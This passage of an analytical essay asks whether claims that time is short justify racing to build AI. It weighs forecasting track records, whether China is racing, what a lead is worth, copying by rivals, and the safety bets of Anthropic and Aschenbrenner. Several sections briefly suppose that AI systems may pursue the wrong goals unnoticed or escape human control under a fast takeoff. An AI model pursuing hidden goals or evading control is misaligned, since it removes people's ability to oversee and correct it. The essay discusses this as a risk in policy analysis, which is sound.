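None of this work shows how often people who say a window is closing turn out to be right, which is what the minister would like to know. Van Evera names ten windows that led to war without reward, including Germany's in 1914 and Japan's in 1941, and three where war was rewarded: Japan's in 1904, Israel's in 1967 and the American one against Iraq in 1991. Three out of thirteen is 23 percent, but that is not the chance that the adviser's window is real. Van Evera was giving examples, and he sorted them by whether war was rewarded, so Japan's 1941 window is among the failures even though it was real.

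The count also leaves out windows that states saw and didn't use, which rarely become famous. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 and never attacked the Soviet Union to preserve it, which *Historical Trends on Preemption* attributes mainly to a strong moral aversion to starting wars. According to Military Strategy Magazine, states facing a rising rival have usually responded by counter-balancing, such as by buying weapons and conscripting soldiers.

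It also leaves out people who failed to act on a real window. Britain and France were militarily stronger than Germany in the early 1930s but were quickly losing that advantage, while Hitler kept promising peace. His propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, later said France should have attacked while Germany was weak. In 1939 Finland bargained with Stalin without realising that refusal meant war, and he attacked soon after talks began. Van Evera thinks the Finns would probably have conceded enough to keep the peace if they had had more time.

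In a systematic count, Dan Reiter found that only three of 67 wars since 1815 were preemptive, meaning that a state struck first because it thought an attack was imminent. His count shows how often wars start from such fears, but not how often the fears were justified. Van Evera wrote that testing whether windows make war more common across history would take a massive effort to collect data, and he didn't attempt it.

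The minister therefore has no historical figure to replace the 30 percent in the earlier example. Van Evera's judgement is a reason to use a somewhat lower figure when the claim is about a military rival, but it doesn't establish how much lower. Belfield's cases are more useful for deciding what to investigate. The adviser's two-year figure may describe what the rival could do if it tried, so the minister still needs evidence that the rival has decided to try.

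## Have people with a stake in AI predicted it too soon?

In July 2019, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, called short timelines a scam. She argued that people working on AI had strong reasons to say AGI was near whether or not it was. If she was right, their forecasts should have turned out too early. That can now be partly tested, because many forecasters have since put dates on what they expected, and some of those dates have passed.

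### The "AI timelines scam"

People who ask for a lot of money have to say that their project is worth it, and an AI project is worth more if AI is close. Taylor's example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. By her account, the European Union gave the project 1.3 billion euros, and it failed.

Taylor thought fear of a rival could also bring in money. In conversations about AI risk, she had heard people say that DeepMind or China would soon build AGI and wouldn't make it safe, so "we" had to build it first. They also said they had to discuss strategy in private to avoid giving others ideas. Taylor saw little evidence for these claims and compared them to the missile gap, which she called a lie by the US Air Force. A reader objected that her own reference described an intelligence failure that politicians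 exploited. That description is closer to what Ellsberg remembered.

Taylor's last evidence was how AI researchers treat critics. Researchers shunned the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus after he argued in 1965 that the methods of the day couldn't produce AGI. In 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, now seemed to accept limits that Marcus had described years earlier. Most of the replies were critical. Zachary Lipton, an AI professor, told him that saying something louder wasn't the same as saying it first. Taylor took this as admitting that Marcus was right while attacking him for saying so.

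This part of Taylor's case is weak. Dreyfus's critics thought AGI was close, but many of Marcus's critics thought hardly anyone serious was claiming that. Lipton replied that Taylor had quoted him slightly out of context and that he was considerably more sceptical about near-term AGI than Marcus. She apologised and added a note to the essay.

### Scott Alexander's replies

Scott Alexander thought Taylor could have written "an equally compelling essay" alleging a bias towards long timelines. If critics could write such an essay whatever the truth was, reading one shouldn't change anybody's mind. He compared Taylor's argument to calling the Democratic Party a scam because family ties and advertising bias people towards it, without asking whether the same is true of the Republican Party.

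Other readers pointed to pressures to predict late dates. Some researchers had lived through "AI winters", when funding fell sharply after grand promises failed, and they feared another. Researchers could also get most of the benefits of hype, with less risk to their reputations, by saying that AGI was far off but that narrower AI would be hugely useful. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, repeatedly told the public that truly intelligent machines were very far away. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said something similar in 2018, though he had about as large a stake in AGI as anyone.

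Taylor answered that she couldn't have written the opposite essay without lying. She pointed out that judges still hear cases, even though a lawyer can argue for anything, because some cases turn out stronger than others. That is a fair reply to the claim that both essays would be equally good. But a judge hears both sides, and Taylor had presented only one. Alexander suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which would have been a better way to show which pressure was stronger.

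He also objected to the word "scam". He expected that Taylor would be offended if he called her a liar and then explained that he only meant she was probably biased, like everybody else. Taylor replied that she didn't know how conscious Bernie Madoff was of lying to his investors, but she knew he had run a pyramid scheme. The comparison doesn't quite work. People can follow the money to establish that Madoff ran a pyramid scheme, without knowing what he believed, but in 2019 there was no similar way to establish that short timelines were false.

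Taylor acknowledged that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had thought the technical arguments for near-term AGI were any good. So her suspicion about motives depended partly on a technical judgement that the essay didn't defend. One critic looked for a defence in a draft of her technical case. The draft compared human-level AI with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing against itself. It gave a 99 percent chance that training a human-level AI would take more than 10,000 times as many lifetimes of experience as AlphaZero had taken games. The critic put the chance nearer 50 percent. That disagreement mattered far more to the timeline than anyone's salary did, and they could discuss it without questioning anyone's motives.

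Six years later, one participant in the discussion wrote that AI's boosters, "whatever their incentives", had been right in 2019 about the direction of AI. The participant said that people had drastically underrated AI, and that their own view of its practical effects had been far too pessimistic. But they also suggested that "AGI" may have been the wrong word for what was coming, and that some boosters had argued badly.

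Another reader thought events had vindicated the technology executives in Taylor's essay, 73 percent of whom had said that AGI would arrive within ten years. That deadline is 2029, so their prediction has not yet proved right or wrong.

### Older tests of bias

Some people hope AGI will cure ageing, and others would just like to see it. Either wish could lead them to expect it within their lifetimes. The writer Kevin Kelly proposed what he called the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that favourable predictions about future technology usually fall at the latest date the person making them could live to see.

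Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive just before they die. For 65 past predictions, they could compare the predicted date with the year the forecaster would turn 80, their rough estimate of when that person would die. They found little sign that predictions clustered just before the forecasters' expected deaths. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of -0.017 between forecasters' ages and how many years away they placed human-level AI. If everyone had placed AI at the end of their own life, the correlation would have been close to -1, because older people would have given much shorter forecasts.

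However, Armstrong and Sotala found that the most common prediction put AI 15 to 25 years away. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* quotes Bostrom calling twenty years "the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change". That is near enough to interest people and far enough off that nobody will check for a while. Anyone who made a 15-to-25-year prediction before 1987 had been proved wrong by 2012. So for several decades, people who said AI was coming fairly soon were usually too early, though they don't seem to have based their dates on when they expected to die.

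The 2012 paper also mistakenly concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, which would suggest that AI researchers had no special insight. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) traced the mistake to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

AI Impacts' comparison, which is also dated now, found that AGI researchers gave dates for AI that were about two decades earlier than those of other AI researchers. When AI Impacts published it, nobody could tell whether the AGI researchers' dates were too early or the other researchers' dates were too late.

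People can also reverse their suspicions about forecasters without much new evidence about them. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's later blog, used to think that many forecasts were too early because people wanted to live to see AGI. After a discussion of a forecast Ajeya Cotra had made at Open Philanthropy, the reader decided that social pressure had pushed such forecasts later instead. The reader admitted that this theory was "worryingly difficult to properly falsify".

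### Who was furthest off?

By October 2026 there was a better record of forecasts to examine, and Todd found that AI experts, superforecasters and the public had all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred. Many of his figures come from LEAP, a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025. He was more optimistic than most of the panel about FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, and expected AI to score 32 percent by the end of 2026. It scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but their combined revenue was already running at $100 billion a year by July.

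The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand researchers with papers at leading AI conferences, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd himself had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few people who expected rapid progress in maths. When he predicted it in July 2025, Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Anyone who trusted Marcus because he was a critic, and doubted Schmidt because he was an AI booster, would have been badly wrong about maths.

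Todd's results, set beside what each group might gain from near dates, look like this:

| Group | Possible gain from near dates | Error over the 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | Investment | Slightly too early |
| AI experts | Funding and status | Too late |
| Writers of *AI 2027* | Attention to AI safety | Somewhat too early overall, too late on revenue |
| Superforecasters | Nothing obvious | Much too late |
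| The general public | Nothing obvious | Much too late |

If people's stake in AI were a good guide to the direction of their errors, the first three groups would all have been too early and the last two roughly right. Company leaders were too early, and *AI 2027* was somewhat early, since AI has moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in its scenario. But AI experts, the group most like the researchers Taylor was worried about, were not too early. Nor does this guess cover the size of the errors, the largest of which came from people with no obvious stake.

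Todd had something to gain from showing that progress was fast, because in March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and readers had accused him of believing executives' hype. But most of his evidence is test scores and revenue figures that other people can check, and he reports that several of his own forecasts were wrong.

His verdict on company leaders is less precise than his others, because a speech is harder to score than an answer to a forecasting question. It also depends on how late a prediction can come true and still count as right. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks some of the most prominent public predictions, and by August it had settled five of them. Only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. In the other four cases,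 the forecasters had expected too much too soon. Elon Musk had predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

Five famous predictions are a tiny sample, and predictions that little will happen rarely become famous. But the Ledger and Todd can both be right about the same executive. If he predicts that something will happen in six months and it takes fifteen, the Ledger records a miss, while Todd sees a slightly optimistic forecast.

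An adviser who is only slightly too optimistic by Todd's standard could still be wrong about the tests. Todd's rule stretches six months to as much as 18. If the minister stretched the adviser's two years in the same proportion, the rival could take up to six years. If the rival is equally likely to arrive in any month of those six years, the chance that it arrives during eight months of tests falls from a third to a ninth. In the earlier worked example, scrapping the tests was the better choice only if the chance of a serious flaw was below about 6 percent. That threshold would now be about 2 percent.

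### Other scorecards

Taylor, who grades AI predictions every year, got a different result from Todd. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she found that predictions about 2025 had mostly overestimated AI's progress. She noted that people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to make striking predictions about the near future. Todd's sample avoids much of this problem because he drew heavily on a panel in which everyone, including people who expected little, answered the same questions. His scoring also extends ten months later than hers, and AI improved a great deal in that time.

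The direction of error also depends on the subject. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that asked about benchmark scores, dangerous capabilities, revenue and public attention. One participant was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. The mid-year review *Hurtling through 2026* found that maths was well ahead of its writer's predictions, but that logistics and video were only roughly on track. A scorecard that includes a lot of maths will make the optimists of 2025 look especially accurate.

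In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport responded to the failed forecast about agents by giving up on predictions altogether and concentrating on the effects AI already had. A reader who did the same at the end of 2025 would have been poorly prepared for 2026.

### Being right in a fast period

Someone who always says that AI is about to take off will look like an excellent forecaster whenever it does. We therefore can't tell from the past 18 months whether company leaders were following the evidence or would have said "soon" regardless. In the Bayesian example, an adviser with a stake had a 60 percent chance of claiming a window when there wasn't one. To estimate that chance, we have to see what people say when progress is slow. Many of the older predictions were set 20 years ahead and proved wrong. They are a reason for caution, although most of the people who made them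 don't run AI companies today.

Forecasters could guard against this by saying in advance what would change their minds. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposed that people worried about AI doom should seriously reconsider if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically as it did in June 2025. Valentine suspected that by then the community would have moved its dates back a little and would still be saying that AGI was just around the corner. Unlike Taylor's essay, the proposal has a date, but Valentine admitted to not knowing how to define "basically". AI has improved so fast since then that 2028 probably won't feel like 2025 in most respects. That wouldn't entirely refute Valentine, who was complaining about how people talk about the threat and never denied that AI was advancing.

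### From forecasts to policies

Executives who wanted to speed up AI development and safety advocates who wanted to slow it down have both forecast rapid progress. Progress was rapid, but that can't have proved both groups right about policy.

The journalist Dylan Matthews warned in 2015 that speculation about AI risk was distracting effective altruists. In *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, he now calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong. He credits the early worriers for taking seriously the possibility that AI would be a huge deal, rather than for any one forecast. In a forum discussion of the article, a reader who had once thought AI would amount to nothing now thought the safety community had been right about AI's progress and even too cautious. The reader said that whether the community had changed much about AI risk was "a different debate".

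People who forecast AI's abilities well probably understand something about how AI improves, so their next forecast of its abilities deserves more weight. It is less clear that they understand how governments behave or know whether a given safety method works. Szilárd, for example, knew more than almost anyone about what a chain reaction could do, but that didn't help him guess what Germany would decide.

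AI's effects on the economy are a separate question from its abilities. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* examines the argument of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who accept that AI may transform society but expect this to take decades. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, though they were wrong about AI's abilities in maths. If AI's abilities keep improving quickly but companies and governments are slow to use them, a country whose model comes second may have longer to catch up than the date of its rival's model suggests.

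Some policies don't depend much on when AGI arrives. The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause on building more advanced AI, argues in *Enough about AI timelines we already know what we need to* that most changes in timelines don't matter to people with a strong plan. If a pause is right whether AGI is three years away or thirty, an accurate forecast of three years does little to support it, so its supporters have to show that AI is dangerous and that a pause would help.

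The minister should also judge the adviser's forecast separately from his claim about the tests. If the adviser had predicted the last three years of AI progress better than anyone in the ministry, the minister should give his two-year estimate more weight. But to judge whether the tests are worth eight months, the minister would do better to ask the testers what they found in the last ten models.

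## Is urgency a good reason to race, or a convenient one?

Even if the adviser is right about the two years, the minister still has to decide how to use them. The adviser recommends racing, which means speeding up development mainly to stay ahead of a rival. Written out, the case for racing has four premises:

1. A rival is racing.
2. Whoever gets there first gains a lasting lead.
3. Going faster changes who gets there first.
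4. The gain from being first exceeds the danger that haste adds.

The conclusion depends on all four premises, and few people can judge them all. An intelligence officer might find out whether a rival is racing, but probably can't tell whether haste makes a model harder to control.

Accelerationists, who want AI developed faster and with fewer restraints, usually name China as the rival. Some safety advocates make the same argument about a less careful company.

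### "I've heard things"

An April 2026 New Yorker profile of Sam Altman reported that in 2017 Altman, already one of OpenAI's leaders, began telling US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of government money to keep up. Landymore recounts in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* that when officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

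Landymore takes this to mean that Altman made the story up. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, reports more cautiously that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. Altman may have believed the story. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and a worried person could have heard rumours of it and imagined something much bigger. But Altman gave no details that could be checked to the people best able to check them, and someone who feared a real Chinese programme would normally have wanted them to find it.

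The profile also describes OpenAI's leaders discussing rivalry between governments as a way to raise money. Greg Brockman, another founder, reportedly proposed playing world powers such as China and Russia against one another. Jack Clark, then the policy director, called the idea a prisoner's dilemma that made refusing to fund OpenAI "kind of dangerous". The leaders dropped it after some employees threatened to quit. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* reports that OpenAI calls this description "ridiculous". Altman called the profile "incendiary" in a blog post and admitted to many mistakes. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* includes no response from him to the 2017 claim.

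### Is China racing?

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and one of its members told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the commission's 793-page report, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it.

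There is better evidence, and it is mixed. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, China's fullest plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, most urgently to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. China's March 2026 five-year plan mentions AGI, but commits the country only to "explore development paths" for it. The government has made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a serious state project would require. Obsolete considers even the 2017 plan's target of a 1 trillion yuan AI industry by 2030 to be ordinary industrial ambition.

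The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* concludes that American companies are racing to AGI and China is not. But some Chinese companies are trying to build it too. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to. These companies have much less money than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists think that AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world, so they doubt that ever larger language models will lead to it.

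Even so, the Chinese companies are close. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) used benchmark scores to compare models that anyone can download with the best closed models available to the public. On December 3, the best downloadable model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind. This comparison leaves out unreleased models. Altman said in September that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. Chinese companies may have unreleased models as well.

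Chinese companies are competing to build AGI and are not far behind, but the public evidence mostly suggests that the Chinese state is not running a crash programme. Someone can easily prove that the companies are competing and then ask for measures that only a state crash programme would justify.

Public documents can't rule out a secret programme. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) say only that China isn't obviously racing in public, and they cite an NBC News report that people in China have started to talk about superintelligence. They also point out that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government consistently trying to win a race wouldn't do.

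### What a lead is worth

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought AGI could arrive as soon as 2027. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* he wrote that superintelligence would give its owner "a decisive economic and military advantage", and that the survival of the free world would be at stake. He wanted the United States to build a trillion dollars' worth of computing and power capacity to stay ahead of China.

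A lead is decisive only if it lasts long enough to use. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that a lead in AI usually won't, because knowledge about AI spreads easily. OpenAI kept its methods largely secret when it released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model. Arbel and Tokson grant that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and manufacturing skill, which are much harder to copy than ideas.

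In a comment on Obsolete's article, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asked what a country would do with a one-year lead if it got AGI before its rival. It could hack the rival's laboratories, try to get the United Nations to authorise air strikes on them, or sell the rival access. It could also do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid growth until the rival caught up. Gwern thought that asking the AGIs for a better idea was not a plan if the country would refuse to carry out any of the remaining options. He also passed on the impressions of Steve Hsu, a longtime China hawk who had recently met investors, officials and researchers there. Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race. The people he met expected to catch up a few years after the Americans and make most of the money.

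This was one visitor's account from 2024, and the country has changed since. But Gwern's question doesn't depend on that account. Anyone who recommends racing should be able to say what winning would look like.

The best answer is that AI might improve itself so quickly that a short lead becomes an enormous one. Suppose, for simplicity, that a single scale can measure an AI system's abilities. A three-month lead would then make a country's AI eight times as capable as its rival's if abilities double every month, but only about 1.2 times as capable if they double every year. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement will stay exponential, since shortages of hardware and electricity are likely to slow it. If it does slow, a rival that starts improving its own systems a little later will close most of the gap.

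Raschka's estimate both supports and weakens the argument for racing. A rival only three months behind is a serious competitor, but the leader has evidently been unable to widen the gap. Anyone who believes both that China is right behind and that the winner will stay far ahead has to assume a fast takeoff. Winning would be most valuable in a fast takeoff, but hurrying would also be most dangerous, because people would have the least time to notice that a system was pursuing the wrong goals.

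### When the rival copies

Suppose the minister's country is three months ahead and the tests take eight months. If the rival works independently, the tests put the country five months behind. If the rival mostly copies, testing slows the rival down too, because there is nothing new to copy until the tests are over.

Suppose a country leads its rival by 3 months, and running every test would delay it by 8 months. If each month of that delay also delays the rival by c months, the lead after testing is 3 − 8(1 − c) months. This is positive when c is greater than 0.625, so a rival that depends heavily on copying would stay behind even if the country ran every test.

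Nobody has measured c, but it is probably well above zero for some companies. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Training a new model on an existing model's answers is a cheap way to catch up. Moonshot makes Kimi, the model in Raschka's comparison. Anthropic wants tighter limits on what China can obtain, so it has an interest in publicising such copying, but its figures are specific enough that a false report would be risky.

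A follower can copy only up to the leader's latest model, and then must find the next step itself. c would probably fall during a long halt, so copying is a better argument for keeping eight months of tests than for stopping for five years.

Speeding up can also make a rival try harder. Arbel and Tokson describe the race as a possible "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true through the actions it inspires. One government speeds up to be safe, the other sees this as a threat and speeds up too, and neither gains much on the other. Transformer gives a small example from 2025, when the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring the country in a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was then at a conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said the opening line made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety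 guardrails.

One conversation can't show how much what Americans say influences Chinese policy. But if the influence is large, people who warn of a race will appear to have been right even if their warnings helped start it.

### Weighing the danger

Suppose racing raises a country's chance of being first by 20 percentage points and the chance that humanity loses control of AI by 4. Racing is then worthwhile only if losing control would be less than five times as bad as letting the rival win. Two people can agree on both probabilities and still disagree about racing because they disagree about whether permanent tyranny or extinction would be worse.

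Officials sometimes state the result of this comparison without showing how they made it. Arbel and Tokson report that when Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to integrate AI into many of their systems, he said that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". He may be right about a particular system, such as one that plans deliveries of spare parts, but it is much harder to see how he could know this about military AI in general.

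Alexandr Wang has both promoted the AI race and warned about its effects. In January 2025, when he ran Scale AI, which had won a $249 million defence deal, he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The same year, he, Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* that fear of falling behind could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. They compared this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Wanting to win the race is compatible with fearing what it will do to people's judgement, but the advertisement left out that fear.

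Aschenbrenner had a more developed answer. He argued that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it by spending the extra time on alignment during the intelligence explosion. This is the kind of pause that worried Bostrom least, and it would make racing a way to gain time for safety work.

Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner's plan assumes too much. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war, and then accept American terms. The US government would have to care enough about safety to use its lead to improve it, and they think the Trump administration has shown little sign of that. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator at home. A simpler difficulty is that a leader who is three months ahead can pause for three months at most, and the plan may need much longer.

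The minister can ask the adviser how large a lead would be enough to bring the tests back. If the adviser can give a figure, the race has a purpose. If no lead would be enough, he is using the rival as an excuse to abolish the tests, which he wanted to do before anyone worried about the rival.

### Altman's surplus of chips

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman gave a reason to hurry that had nothing to do with China. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff, partly because of the danger of a "compute overhang", a surplus of computing power that developers could suddenly put to use.

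Suppose, for example, that the first AGI needs a million chips to do the work of a thousand researchers. If it arrives when the world has two million suitable chips, its developers can quickly double its output, but no more. If it arrives ten years later, when there are a hundred million, they could soon have the equivalent of a hundred thousand researchers. By this reasoning, an earlier AGI gives people more time to adapt after it arrives.

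In 2023 the shortage of chips was a reason for OpenAI to move quickly. A year later it was a reason to make more chips, and Altman was looking for investors to pay for a vast expansion of the world's supply. Lovely's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* compares the two positions. Both suited a company that wanted to grow, but if a large stock of chips makes AGI more dangerous, a company worried about safety should be reluctant to add to it.

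The two can be reconciled honestly. Chips aren't a surplus if developers use them as fast as factories make them, because AI then improves steadily as the supply grows. But a company could switch millions of chips from answering customers' questions to doing AI research, so the danger remains even when the chips are in use. When *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions* appeared on the forum LessWrong, readers disagreed about whether more chips would make takeoff faster at all. Extra chips could make takeoff both start and end sooner, and takeoff gets faster only if the end moves forward by more than the start.

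Altman may also have changed his mind about how fast takeoff would be, or decided that someone else would make the chips anyway. Either would be a respectable reason to want more chips. But the 2023 argument for hurrying depended on keeping the surplus small, so anyone who abandons that goal needs a different reason to hurry.

### The careful developer

Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic in 2021, then built the same kind of technology. The company has been open about how odd this looks. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, "it's better to have safety-focused AI developers at the frontier" than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

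This is a racing argument in which the rival is a careless developer. It requires less than Aschenbrenner's argument does, because Anthropic only has to be near enough to the front to study the most capable models and influence what other companies and governments do, rather than win a permanent lead.

Suppose a careless developer would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 20 percent and a careful one with a probability of 10 percent. If the careful developer stays out of the race, the risk is 20 percent. If it joins and has a 30 percent chance of winning, the risk falls to 17 percent. But its entry may also make everyone hurry. If that adds more than three percentage points to the risk no matter who wins, staying out would have been safer.

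Neither Anthropic nor its critics can measure those three points. But any group that trusts itself more than the companies already at the frontier can make the same argument, and each group that acts on it gives the next group another rival to worry about. Taylor heard a version of it in 2019, when the feared rivals were DeepMind and China.

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement whose signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, they accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited its February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than a thousand signatures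 within a week.

The signers could be right about Anthropic without refuting its argument, which requires only that Anthropic be safer than whoever would take its place. To refute it, critics would need to show that Anthropic's rivals are no more careless, or that its presence has sped everyone up by enough to cancel the benefit. The number of signers is evidence of distrust, but they ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

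The charge of racing to be first is more damaging. A developer can be at the frontier without being ahead of everybody. If Anthropic is leading, its own argument justifies going fast enough to keep up with careless rivals, but no faster. METR's estimate that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate doesn't settle whether it went faster than that, because its competitors may have sped up just as much and Anthropic can't observe their internal progress. But given that estimate, the company should be able to explain how it would recognise a lead and what it would do with one.

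The bet has also been profitable. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reported that Anthropic hoped to go public at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A developer at the frontier needs enormous sums for chips, so it can describe almost any commercial success as good for safety. That description may be true, but it is hard to name a profitable decision that the developer couldn't defend in the same way.

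One might look for measures that Anthropic supports even though they would disadvantage it. Its support for chip export controls isn't a good example, since these restrict Chinese rivals and not Anthropic. Support for domestic regulation should be a better one, but Axios notes that critics accuse both Anthropic and OpenAI of favouring rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. In the same interview, Altman criticised "doomerism" adopted to gain more power or control. He didn't name anyone, and the same accusation could as easily be made against a company that warned of a Chinese AGI project while asking for billions.

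### Believers and profiteers

People who want to win contracts and people who are sincerely afraid can make the same claim about China, and it can be true. Chinese companies are about as close behind as the benchmarks suggest, regardless of who says so. Transformer's article, which is highly critical of the race story, accepts that some of its proponents are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

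Aschenbrenner may well be both a believer and a profiteer. Lawfare noted when his essay came out that he was already raising money for an investment fund based on its thesis. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy…* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the fund had reached $1.5 billion by October 2025. It kept growing until July 2026. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) puts it at $45 billion before AI-related shares fell, though Hedgeweek says only that it managed more than $20 billion. Aschenbrenner had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital, and when the banks demanded more collateral, he had to sell most of the fund's public holdings at a discount. About $10 billion was left, which by November included an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic.

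A critic can treat the fund as a motive for the essay, but it is also evidence that he meant what he wrote, because someone who privately thought AI was overhyped would be unlikely to borrow so heavily to bet on it. The bet was narrower than the essay's argument, though. In March, Fortune (2026) described a portfolio built around electricity and computing capacity, with a fuel-cell company as its largest holding. Those investments pay off if companies spend heavily on data centres, whether or not AGI arrives in 2027 or China is racing. So neither his gains nor his losses in July settle whether the racing argument is right.

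His stake has also grown since he wrote in June 2024. He had an idea and some prospective investors then, and today he has billions of dollars that a long pause in AI development could wipe out. This is more reason to discount what he says about a pause now than what he wrote then.

Motive seems to influence what people propose to do about China more than whether they think China is a competitor. The Biden administration wanted to win by keeping advanced chips out of China, and Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, agreed. Nvidia, which sells the chips, holds that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Some of Trump's advisers don't believe AGI is near but still talk of a race, which they expect to win by getting other countries to adopt American technology. They can all be right that China is a serious competitor, but not about the remedy, and each company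 recommends the remedy that suits its business.

OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration on its AI plan is a similar case. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China, with at least one in every policy proposal, including those on building data centres, increasing government use of AI and loosening copyright. Some of these proposals would plausibly help an American company stay ahead. But it would be surprising, just as Lewis found Oliver's case for opera surprising, if everything OpenAI wanted were also what the country needed to beat China. The submission would be more convincing if it had included something the company would rather not do, such as paying for much stronger protection against Chinese spies.

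Critics of the race story have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has close links with Anthropic and helped fund two institutions that shaped Biden's chip policy. The article still criticises that policy and names Anthropic's chief executive as one of the main people promoting the race, so on those points it deserves somewhat more trust than its funding would suggest.

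## When does urgency justify secrecy?

If a rival mostly copies, a country might protect its lead by hiding its methods, without dropping any tests. An adviser who says time is short may therefore ask for secrecy as well as speed. Unlike other steps taken in a hurry, secrecy removes the means of checking whether time is short. If the minister scraps the tests, other people can still look for evidence that the rival is two years away, but hardly anyone can once the minister classifies that evidence. A mistake may then last longer, as it did with the missile gap.

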